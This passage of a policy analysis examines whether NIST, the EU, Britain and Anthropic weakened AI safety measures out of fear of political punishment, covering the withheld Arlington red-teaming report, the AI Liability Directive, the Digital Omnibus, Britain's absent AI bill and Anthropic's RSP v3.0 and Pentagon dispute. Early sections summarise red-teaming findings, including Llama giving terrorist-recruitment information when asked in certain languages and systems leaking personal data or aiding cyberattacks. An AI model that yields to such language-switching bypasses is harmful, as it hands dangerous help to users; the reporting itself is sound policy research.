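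The online round enrolled 457 people, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the organisers' account (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). The organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person event at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises WIRED's article, puts the number of participants at about 40, so people outside the top 30 may also have taken part.

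Four companies had applied to have their systems tested:

- Meta, with its openly available language model Llama
- Anote, with a platform for building AI models
- Synthesia, with a generator of video avatars
- Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco, with a security system for AI

The participants worked in two teams to try to make the systems produce harmful output in six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's AI 600-1 was a useful guide for doing so.

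Participants found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards, The Decoder reported. Llama would provide information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Participants also got other systems to disclose personal data or help with cyberattacks. The total is hard to interpret without the report, because it doesn't show how many attacks failed, how serious the successful ones were or how they were spread across four very different products.

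The finding about NIST's own guidance may have mattered more. Some of its risk categories were reportedly too vague to use in practice. Kennedy and colleagues had designed the exercise partly in response to criticism that popular lists of risks are too general, so the result matched their suspicions. But it came from people who had just tried to apply the categories to real products, three months after NIST released the profile. NIST, or anyone else relying on the text, could have used the finding to write a better version.

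### Why NIST may have held the report back

Citing several unnamed people familiar with the matter, WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had held back this report and other AI documents for fear of clashing with the new administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. People whose work an agency has shelved may prefer a political explanation to a more ordinary one, such as a manager's doubts about its quality. Still, these sources appear to have been closer to the decision than the person in New York who guessed that a super PAC had scared the governor.

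NIST had some reason to be afraid. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which had created much of the agency's new work. Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University, had written that many Republicans saw the AI safety movement as a progressive cause or another attempt at "big tech censorship". A government report on how AI systems spread disinformation could easily have looked like both. But Bloomberg Government found backers of NIST's AI work in both parties, including the Republican senator Mike Rounds, and Ball thought a Republican administration might make focused work on major AI risks easier. Nobody is known to have threatened NIST over this report, so if fear kept it unpublished, this was anticipatory chill.

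A former NIST staff member told WIRED that it had been "very difficult" to release such studies even under Biden. If so, NIST might have withheld the report whoever won the election. However, the same person compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco, which suggests that the difficulty under Biden was political too. "Under Biden" could also include the weeks when NIST was supposedly worrying about Trump, because Biden remained president for 12 weeks after the exercise and officials knew for most of that time who would succeed him.

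NIST may also have just been slow to publish. In November 2025 it published a report on the ARIA pilot, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025), 13 months after the online testing ended. WIRED's article appeared 10 months after the Arlington event, so at NIST's usual pace the missing report may not yet have been late. This explanation has weakened with time, since the Arlington report was apparently still unpublished in late 2026.

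The pilot report also shows that NIST could publish red-teaming results under Trump, including unflattering ones. In one set of 267 judgments, annotators decided 49 times that an application had broken its own rules. But the pilot used much tamer material. According to the instructions reproduced in NIST (2025), red teamers tried to extract plot spoilers for television series, recipes containing forbidden ingredients and false travel directions, which stood in for private information, harmful bias and confident falsehoods. The report called the products "Application A", "B" and "C". The Arlington exercise dealt directly with terrorism and disinformation and involved well-known companies, so officials had more reasons to hesitate. Some of those reasons could have been commercial rather than political, although no company is reported to have objected.

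One participant suspected that the report went unpublished because of hostility to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Another theory is that the government had become more interested in preventing AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. This has some support, because the AI Safety Institute already chaired a taskforce on national security testing, whose members, according to NIST, included the defence, energy and homeland security departments. A study of office software could have lost its supporters as attention shifted to national security, even if no one was afraid to publish it.

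Anticipatory retreat is possible here, and the evidence for it is stronger than in the New York case. It would be probable if one of WIRED's sources had taken part in the decision, or if a memo from those 12 weeks gave the same reason.

### Changes the administration ordered

NIST's more visible changes under Trump followed instructions, so they were not anticipatory. In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk framework. NIST (2026) included the deletions in a March presentation on its tasks under the plan. The agency was still revising the framework in August 2026.

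The revised text may still provide evidence of an anticipatory retreat. Removing only what the White House named would be following an order, but if NIST also cuts the passages on harmful bias, which the instruction does not name, it may have guessed at what else would cause offence. Anyone will be able to check for those cuts by comparing the two versions.

The administration also turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was making the change "under the direction of President Trump", according to a June presentation by NIST (2025). In autumn 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Its evaluations now focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical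 weapons" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

The Action Plan recommended that CAISI, several other agencies and academic partners organise a hackathon, much like the Arlington exercise, to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws. CAISI later took part in a large red-teaming competition with the security company Gray Swan and published what it learned in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. NIST officials were therefore wrong if they expected the new administration to dislike red teaming, though the order to delete "misinformation" suggests that it did dislike the subject of disinformation.

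In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials were reportedly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Within weeks, Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

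Some of the centre's work has still come out during the pause. CAISI posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's article. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the company Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre, along with results for about 30 models. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) said the centre had stopped publishing its research, but by December NIST was seeking comments on a new CAISSI draft about measuring how much AI helps its users.

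### Other standards bodies

There appears to be no comparable public account in which insiders at an international or European standards committee describe finished AI work that the committee withheld out of fear. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such committees do much of their drafting in closed meetings, and companies and national delegations argue over the text as members. If a committee dropped a clause after a member objected, outsiders would have trouble telling a threat from ordinary bargaining over a standard.

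### Why withheld work is hard to detect

A decision not to publish a report can stretch over many months, and the reasons for it may change in that time, whereas legislators amend a bill on a known date. In December 2024 a Biden appointee might have withheld the Arlington report out of fear of the next administration. By March 2025 a new manager might have left it unpublished because he thought it was poor work, or because a superior told him to. All three look the same from outside, but only the first would be anticipatory retreat.

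Agencies also do not normally list the reports they finish but do not publish, so nobody can tell whether NIST withheld more work than usual during the transition. Researchers can make this kind of comparison for state legislation, because they can count how many AI bills a state introduced and how many it passed.

Public records requests help mainly when people know what to ask for. In August 2026 the White House told AI companies about a new framework for testing their models before release, but decided not to publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Because the framework was publicly known, the advocacy group Protect Democracy could request records about it and sue. By mid-September it had obtained 132 pages, which revealed only a little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).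 Nobody could have requested the other NIST documents that WIRED mentioned without first learning that they existed.

The people who know often have reasons to keep quiet. Two former officials spoke about the centre anonymously in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, to avoid repercussions for staff still working there. Kennedy and colleagues, who organised the Arlington exercise, described its design at a workshop in October 2025 but referred only to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although NIST's role had been public since August 2024. They may have been bound by an agreement or just being careful.

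The withholding of the Arlington report was easier to notice than most because the press had covered the exercise in advance, a nonprofit had helped run it, and dozens of outsiders had taken part. When agency staff write an internal study on their own, no outside participants are waiting for the results, so some similar cases probably go unnoticed.

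## The European Union and Britain withdraw or postpone AI laws amid American objections

NIST is part of the US government, so a new president could punish it directly. He does not control the European Union or Britain, but both depend on trade with the United States. Since early 2025 the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over foreign rules it considers unfair to American technology companies. Since then the EU has withdrawn one proposed AI law and postponed much of another, and Britain did not introduce one its government had promised. The EU laws mainly concern harm to individuals from automated systems, for example in hiring, while the British bill would have covered frontier models.

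### How a trade threat differs from a lawsuit

In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum warning that the United States would investigate foreign taxes and regulations that "discriminate" against American firms and penalise them with tariffs (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). One way to do this is through Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative, a member of the president's own administration, both investigate another country's practices and respond with tariffs.

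More specific threats followed in August 2025, when Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminatory. In September, after the European Commission fined Google, he threatened a Section 301 investigation. In December the Trade Representative's office named European companies, including SAP and Spotify, whose American business it might restrict. These threats were mainly about digital taxes, competition fines and rules for online platforms. AI laws were at most a secondary target.

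A government that is sued over a law can win the case, and an investment-treaty dispute ends with a decision by arbitrators, but no court will rule on whether a trade threat was justified. In a Section 301 case, the same administration complains, investigates and decides. American courts can rule on whether a president has the power to impose a particular tariff, and the World Trade Organization can hear a complaint that the tariff breaks trade rules. Neither would settle whether the foreign AI law was good.

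When the only threat is to trade, the lawsuit terms drop out of the simple decision model, and a government should keep its measure if B − fF > b. With the earlier example's figures (B = 100, b = 40, F = 500), it should give way once f, the chance of punishment, passes 12%, however sound the law is. Better lawyers cannot lower that chance, and giving way may not lower it for long, since the other side can make the same threat over the next rule.

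A tariff also falls on exporters who have nothing to do with AI, such as carmakers, which gives them a reason to lobby their own government against the law. A foreign threat can therefore lead to domestic complaints to ministers about jobs, which makes threats harder to separate from lobbying than in the American cases.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm involving AI. A claimant normally has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult if only the company can see how its system works. The directive would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial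 Intelligence liability directive*.

To use the presumption, a claimant would still have had to show that the company had breached a duty and that the system's output had harmed her. If the breach had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did unless the company proved otherwise. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of people who suffer discrimination from AI in recruitment. A rejected applicant could have asked a court to order disclosure of the system's records, to look for evidence of why it had ranked her low.

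On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its annual work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement". That was the second day of the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice-President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation". Fortune reported that he also said the AI future would "not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Datta and Hartmann (2025) reported for the news outlet Euractiv that the Commission had added the directive to its withdrawal list after this criticism. "Added" suggests that an earlier draft had left it out, which would be the best evidence of American influence. But if the speech itself was the cause, officials changed the list within only about a day. An earlier private objection from Washington would fit the timing better, though there is no public evidence of one.

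The official reason is credible. Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025) reports that the proposal had made no significant progress since 2022. Critics thought it overlapped with the EU's new product liability rules. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) acknowledges that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but the directive's supporters had struggled long before Vance spoke.

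Deadlock does not fully explain the timing of the Commission's withdrawal. As recently as July 2024, the Commission had sent Parliament and the member states an updated proposal that gave more responsibility to companies using AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Trump won the US election between that update and the withdrawal, but a new Commission also took office with competitiveness as its main theme. IAPP noted that the technology industry was pushing for simpler regulation. The Commission's new priorities could explain the withdrawal even if it did not fear tariffs.

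The Commission did not appear to rush to satisfy Washington. In March an official told members of the European Parliament that it would make a final decision by August, and it formally withdrew the proposal only later. The product liability rules cover software, but they compensate people for death, injury and damage to property or data. They do not cover discrimination, so a job applicant rejected because of it must still rely on national law.

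### The Digital Omnibus

The second decision concerned the EU's AI Act of 2024, which was already in force and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, some of these are stand-alone systems used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices.

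Companies that develop high-risk systems must manage the risks throughout a system's life, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Companies that use these systems must follow the developer's instructions and monitor the systems' performance. Public bodies and some companies, including banks that use AI to assess credit, must also consider the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system.

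On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties as part of a package to simplify digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament and the member states failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal on 7 May. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started.

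| Rules | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of people without consent, and of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |

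The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The AI Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard would specify how to measure it. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

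This explanation is stronger than most official reasons because outsiders can check it. The Commission's proposal also matched it, since the duties would have started soon after the standards became available, and no later than the dates in the table. But legislators then made those dates fixed, so companies can wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early that year. Fixed dates make planning easier, so this choice isn't a sign of bad faith, but it means late standards explain only part of the delay.

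American objections also don't explain why AI in machinery escaped double regulation under the AI Act and the machinery rules. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes this exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whose country has a large machinery industry. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which blamed heavy regulation for holding back technology companies, appeared two months before Trump's election.

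There is also some evidence of American pressure. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, the Financial Times reported that EU officials had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. The general tariff threats were already public. American companies gain from the delay because they sell high-risk systems in Europe, such as recruitment tools.

However, the Omnibus did not postpone the rules that matter most to American frontier developers, which cover general-purpose models like those made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The US mission to the EU had opposed a code of practice for these models in April 2025, but the Commission published it that July. If officials had been acting mainly out of fear of Washington, they would more likely have started by postponing these rules.

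The same law also created new prohibitions. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says they cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Systems of the latter kind are often called "nudification" apps. Legislators adopted the prohibitions after users of xAI's Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, so they were willing to act on a problem involving a prominent American company. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause in regulation. However, the ban does not help people whom hiring systems reject unfairly in the 16 months before the postponed duties begin.

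### Britain's promised AI bill

Britain never published its bill, so there is no draft to compare. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (UKTN, 2024). After it won, the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, included only a vaguer promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". According to Nover's *From Sunak to Starmer*, the government had pulled an AI bill from the speech at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. Trump's return to office cannot explain this first delay, because he returned after the speech.

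In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he would bring in an AI safety law within a year. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed in 2023 to let governments test their frontier models before release. The bill's main aim was to make these voluntary agreements binding, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025).

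In February 2025, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would delay the bill until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk explained the delay. The technology department told the newspaper that it was refining proposals to "incentivise innovation and investment" and would hold a public consultation.

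The sources' account comes from one newspaper report, and the sources may have opposed the delay and wanted to embarrass ministers. But the account fits the government's other decisions at the time. Britain, like the United States, had just declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI. It also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government could have made either decision because it agreed with Washington, though, rather than because it feared Washington.

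Over the next year, ministers gave different reasons for waiting. In April 2025 Vallance said the law would focus on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (Hersey 2025, *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*). In July he told the House of Lords that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" (Parallel Parliament 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). By December the technology secretary expected no broad AI bill in the next session of Parliament and preferred laws on specific problems, such as protecting children online (Hersey 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones 2026).

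Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, has not introduced an AI bill. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Narayan argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that Narayan had overstated copyright law. Neither claim is relevant to the bill's original purpose, which was to test models mostly built abroad.

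In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill. The clause would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power is less provocative than a duty that applies to every model, because ministers can choose never to use it, but a government determined to avoid any conflict with Washington would be unlikely to have proposed it.

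On 6 December 2026, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that the challenge of regulating AI by law would be if Britain then "lost access to the frontier models". He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) also cites a report from The Guardian that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator.

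Companies give AISI this access voluntarily, so they can withdraw it without breaking any law, and AISI would then know less about the risks of new models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. The law would have secured the access that Reynolds feared losing.

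It is unclear who Reynolds thought would cut Britain off. A company might keep a model out of Britain simply because the required tests cost too much. A company that ended its cooperation with AISI to discourage other countries from regulating would be punishing Britain, as would the US government if it restricted exports in retaliation. Reynolds mentioned great-power competition between the United States and China, so he may have meant the American government, but he is not reported to have described a threat from anyone.

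Reynolds also argued against legislation on its merits, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Most leading developers are in the United States or China, so Britain cannot easily control how they train their models. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, answered that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain. That would work for a company that wants British customers enough to accept testing, but less well for a model that anyone can download.

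British ministers might have avoided an AI law to attract American investment even if nobody had threatened them. In September 2025 American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside a technology agreement between the two governments. Talks on the agreement later stalled over other British rules, including online safety law and a 2% tax on the British revenues of large digital companies.

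Britain has so far kept that tax, although the United States has threatened tariffs over it since 2020 and Starmer's government nearly cut it in return for lower tariffs. So British governments do not give way to every American threat. But repealing a tax reduces revenue and draws public criticism, and campaigners were already urging Burnham not to trade it away. An unpublished bill is easier to delay, because ministers can just say they need more time.

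### Applying the four tests

| Test | Liability directive | Digital Omnibus | British bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat came first, with no ruling | Probably, but by very little if Vance's speech was the trigger | Yes | Not for the 2024 delay; American criticism preceded the later ones |
| Measure became weaker | Withdrawn | Mostly postponed, with a new ban | Never introduced |
| Decision-makers cited the threat | No | No | Anonymous sources in 2025; a minister feared losing access in 2026 |
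| No rival explanation fits better | Fails: years of deadlock | Fails: late standards and European lobbying | Uncertain: investment and doubts about acting alone |

The British bill comes closest to meeting the tests, because a senior minister publicly gave fear of a foreign reaction as a reason not to legislate. His remark deserves some weight because it is awkward for a government that wants to lead the world on AI safety to admit that foreign companies or governments could cut it off. But the remark also gives ministers an excuse for breaking a manifesto promise, and he made it more than two years after the first delay.

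Anticipatory retreat is therefore a serious possibility in Britain, but the evidence is weaker than in Virginia, where legislators could cite a published order and a specific grant. It would become probable if records from early 2025 showed that ministers delayed the bill because they expected retaliation. It is possible but less likely in the two EU decisions, because European governments and companies had their own reasons to want both changes.

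## Anthropic drops its pause commitment, and companies face legal risk for published promises

AI companies can retreat from safety measures more easily than governments, because they can rewrite their own policies without a vote. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped a commitment to pause development if its safeguards against catastrophic risk fell behind its models' abilities. On the same day, the US defence secretary threatened to punish the company unless it removed two limits on military use of Claude, one on autonomous weapons and the other on mass surveillance. Anthropic kept both limits.

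Companies also have a newer legal reason to say less, because California law and federal consumer law can penalise them for failing to do what they said they would.

### The original commitment

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It was the first safety framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

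The policy consisted mainly of if-then promises. Anthropic set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tied each one to stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

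Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate protections were in place. But a footnote contained an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

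The pause therefore depended on competitors' behaviour well before 2026, though many readers took it to be unconditional.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, which includes classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the RSP with pushing it to build these classifiers. The company had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, intending to define them once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

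### What version 3.0 changed

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Required if safeguards were not ready, with the exception for competitors | No general commitment |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out two levels ahead | Set out one level ahead |
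| Models that automate AI research | A written case that risks were acceptable, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A much higher threshold, with a written case only recommended for the industry |
| Future safety goals | Broad standards for higher levels | A detailed public roadmap of nonbinding goals |
| Reporting | Mainly on individual models | An overall risk report every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

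Anthropic weakened its promises for more capable models but did not lower any safeguard already in place. It promised to keep the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. It also said it would make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they proved more effective and cost about the same.

Version 3.0 still leaves some room for delay. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It is therefore most likely to delay a model to finish its safeguards when it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund add that it is uncertain whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

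The new provisions for outside review are narrow. An independent reviewer must examine a risk report only if Anthropic has significantly redacted it and the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. When it released the policy, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review but that it was running pilots. A third party also checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

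### Why Anthropic said it changed the policy

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, which together it called a "structural challenge" for the old policy.

First, measuring whether a model had reached a threshold proved hard. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available.

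Second, Anthropic could not meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting a model against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Third, Anthropic blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped that evidence of dangerous abilities would persuade governments to make every developer adopt similar safeguards, but this had not happened.

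Competition connects the second and third reasons. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Williams and Freund also say the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

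Of these reasons, only the remark about the political climate resembles fear of political punishment. But Anthropic was complaining that governments had not regulated its competitors, and did not say that anyone would punish it for keeping its promise.

### The Pentagon's threat

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned different commitments. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than the public. They could use it for offensive cyber operations, for example, but their contracts prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model.

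In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. Its concessions look like ordinary bargaining with a customer, because the court record contains no mention of a penalty until the following February.

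On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

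Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The penalties were far larger than the contract in dispute, a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million that Anthropic had won in July 2025. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

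Some officials still wanted an agreement. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo said that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also kept negotiating with Anthropic and was discussing how to use its new Mythos model, which made little sense if officials feared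 sabotage. Lin struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The statute Lin applied refers to an adversary who might sabotage a system, but this case involved the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive.

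The two courts also disagreed about what provoked the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

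Henderson described a likely cause of anticipatory retreat, since the ruling gives other suppliers a reason to drop usage limits before the Pentagon objects to them. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies said the penalties could "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. These statements are evidence of fear, but they do not show that any company has dropped a limit because of it.

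Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier injunction was also still open in October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

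Even a complete victory would not restore the lost business. Lin's ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude, and the trade publication MeriTalk reported that by June officials had completed about two-thirds of their move to other suppliers. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), Congress was considering a defence bill in July that would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

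### Why the two commitments fared differently

The evidence is against a connection between the dropped pause commitment and Hegseth's threat, though both came on the same day. Anthropic released version 3.0 with a roadmap and a first risk report, which it must have been preparing before that day's meeting. Hegseth wanted changes to a military contract, and Lin's account doesn't suggest that he asked about pausing development. Anthropic also refused his actual demand two days later, which would be odd if it had weakened its policy to placate him.

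A looser connection is harder to rule out. The press was covering the dispute by January, so Anthropic's leaders finished the policy knowing that the administration was hostile. They might have wanted to seem less likely to slow American AI down. But there is no public evidence that they discussed this, and Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon in its announcement.

Competition explains the change better than legal or political threats do. Anthropic had already made the pause depend on its competitors in October 2024, before Trump's re-election. This is useful evidence because the company wrote that exception when it had no need to justify abandoning the commitment. Its explanation is still partly self-serving, since a company that pauses loses customers as well as influence over safety. But commercial self-interest would also be an alternative to the threat explanation, so it does not support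 that explanation. Anticipatory retreat is therefore unlikely here, although the text of the commitment clearly became weaker.

Anthropic kept its military limits despite a specific, credible and very expensive threat. In the simple decision model, a company should give way to such a threat unless it values the measure very highly. Anthropic said it did, telling the court that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

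Accepting the Pentagon's terms might not have protected Anthropic either. The government later argued that, whatever the contract said, the company could have secretly changed Claude to reflect its own moral views. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms alone would not have spared Anthropic the penalties. Amodei could not have known in February that the government would make this argument, but it weakens the case that accepting would have harmed the company less.

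### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics of version 3.0 say Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was binding and then abandoned it when it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund partly agree. They write that the company gave this impression and didn't correct it, and that some people now trust its other commitments less. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that the biggest change in that version was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

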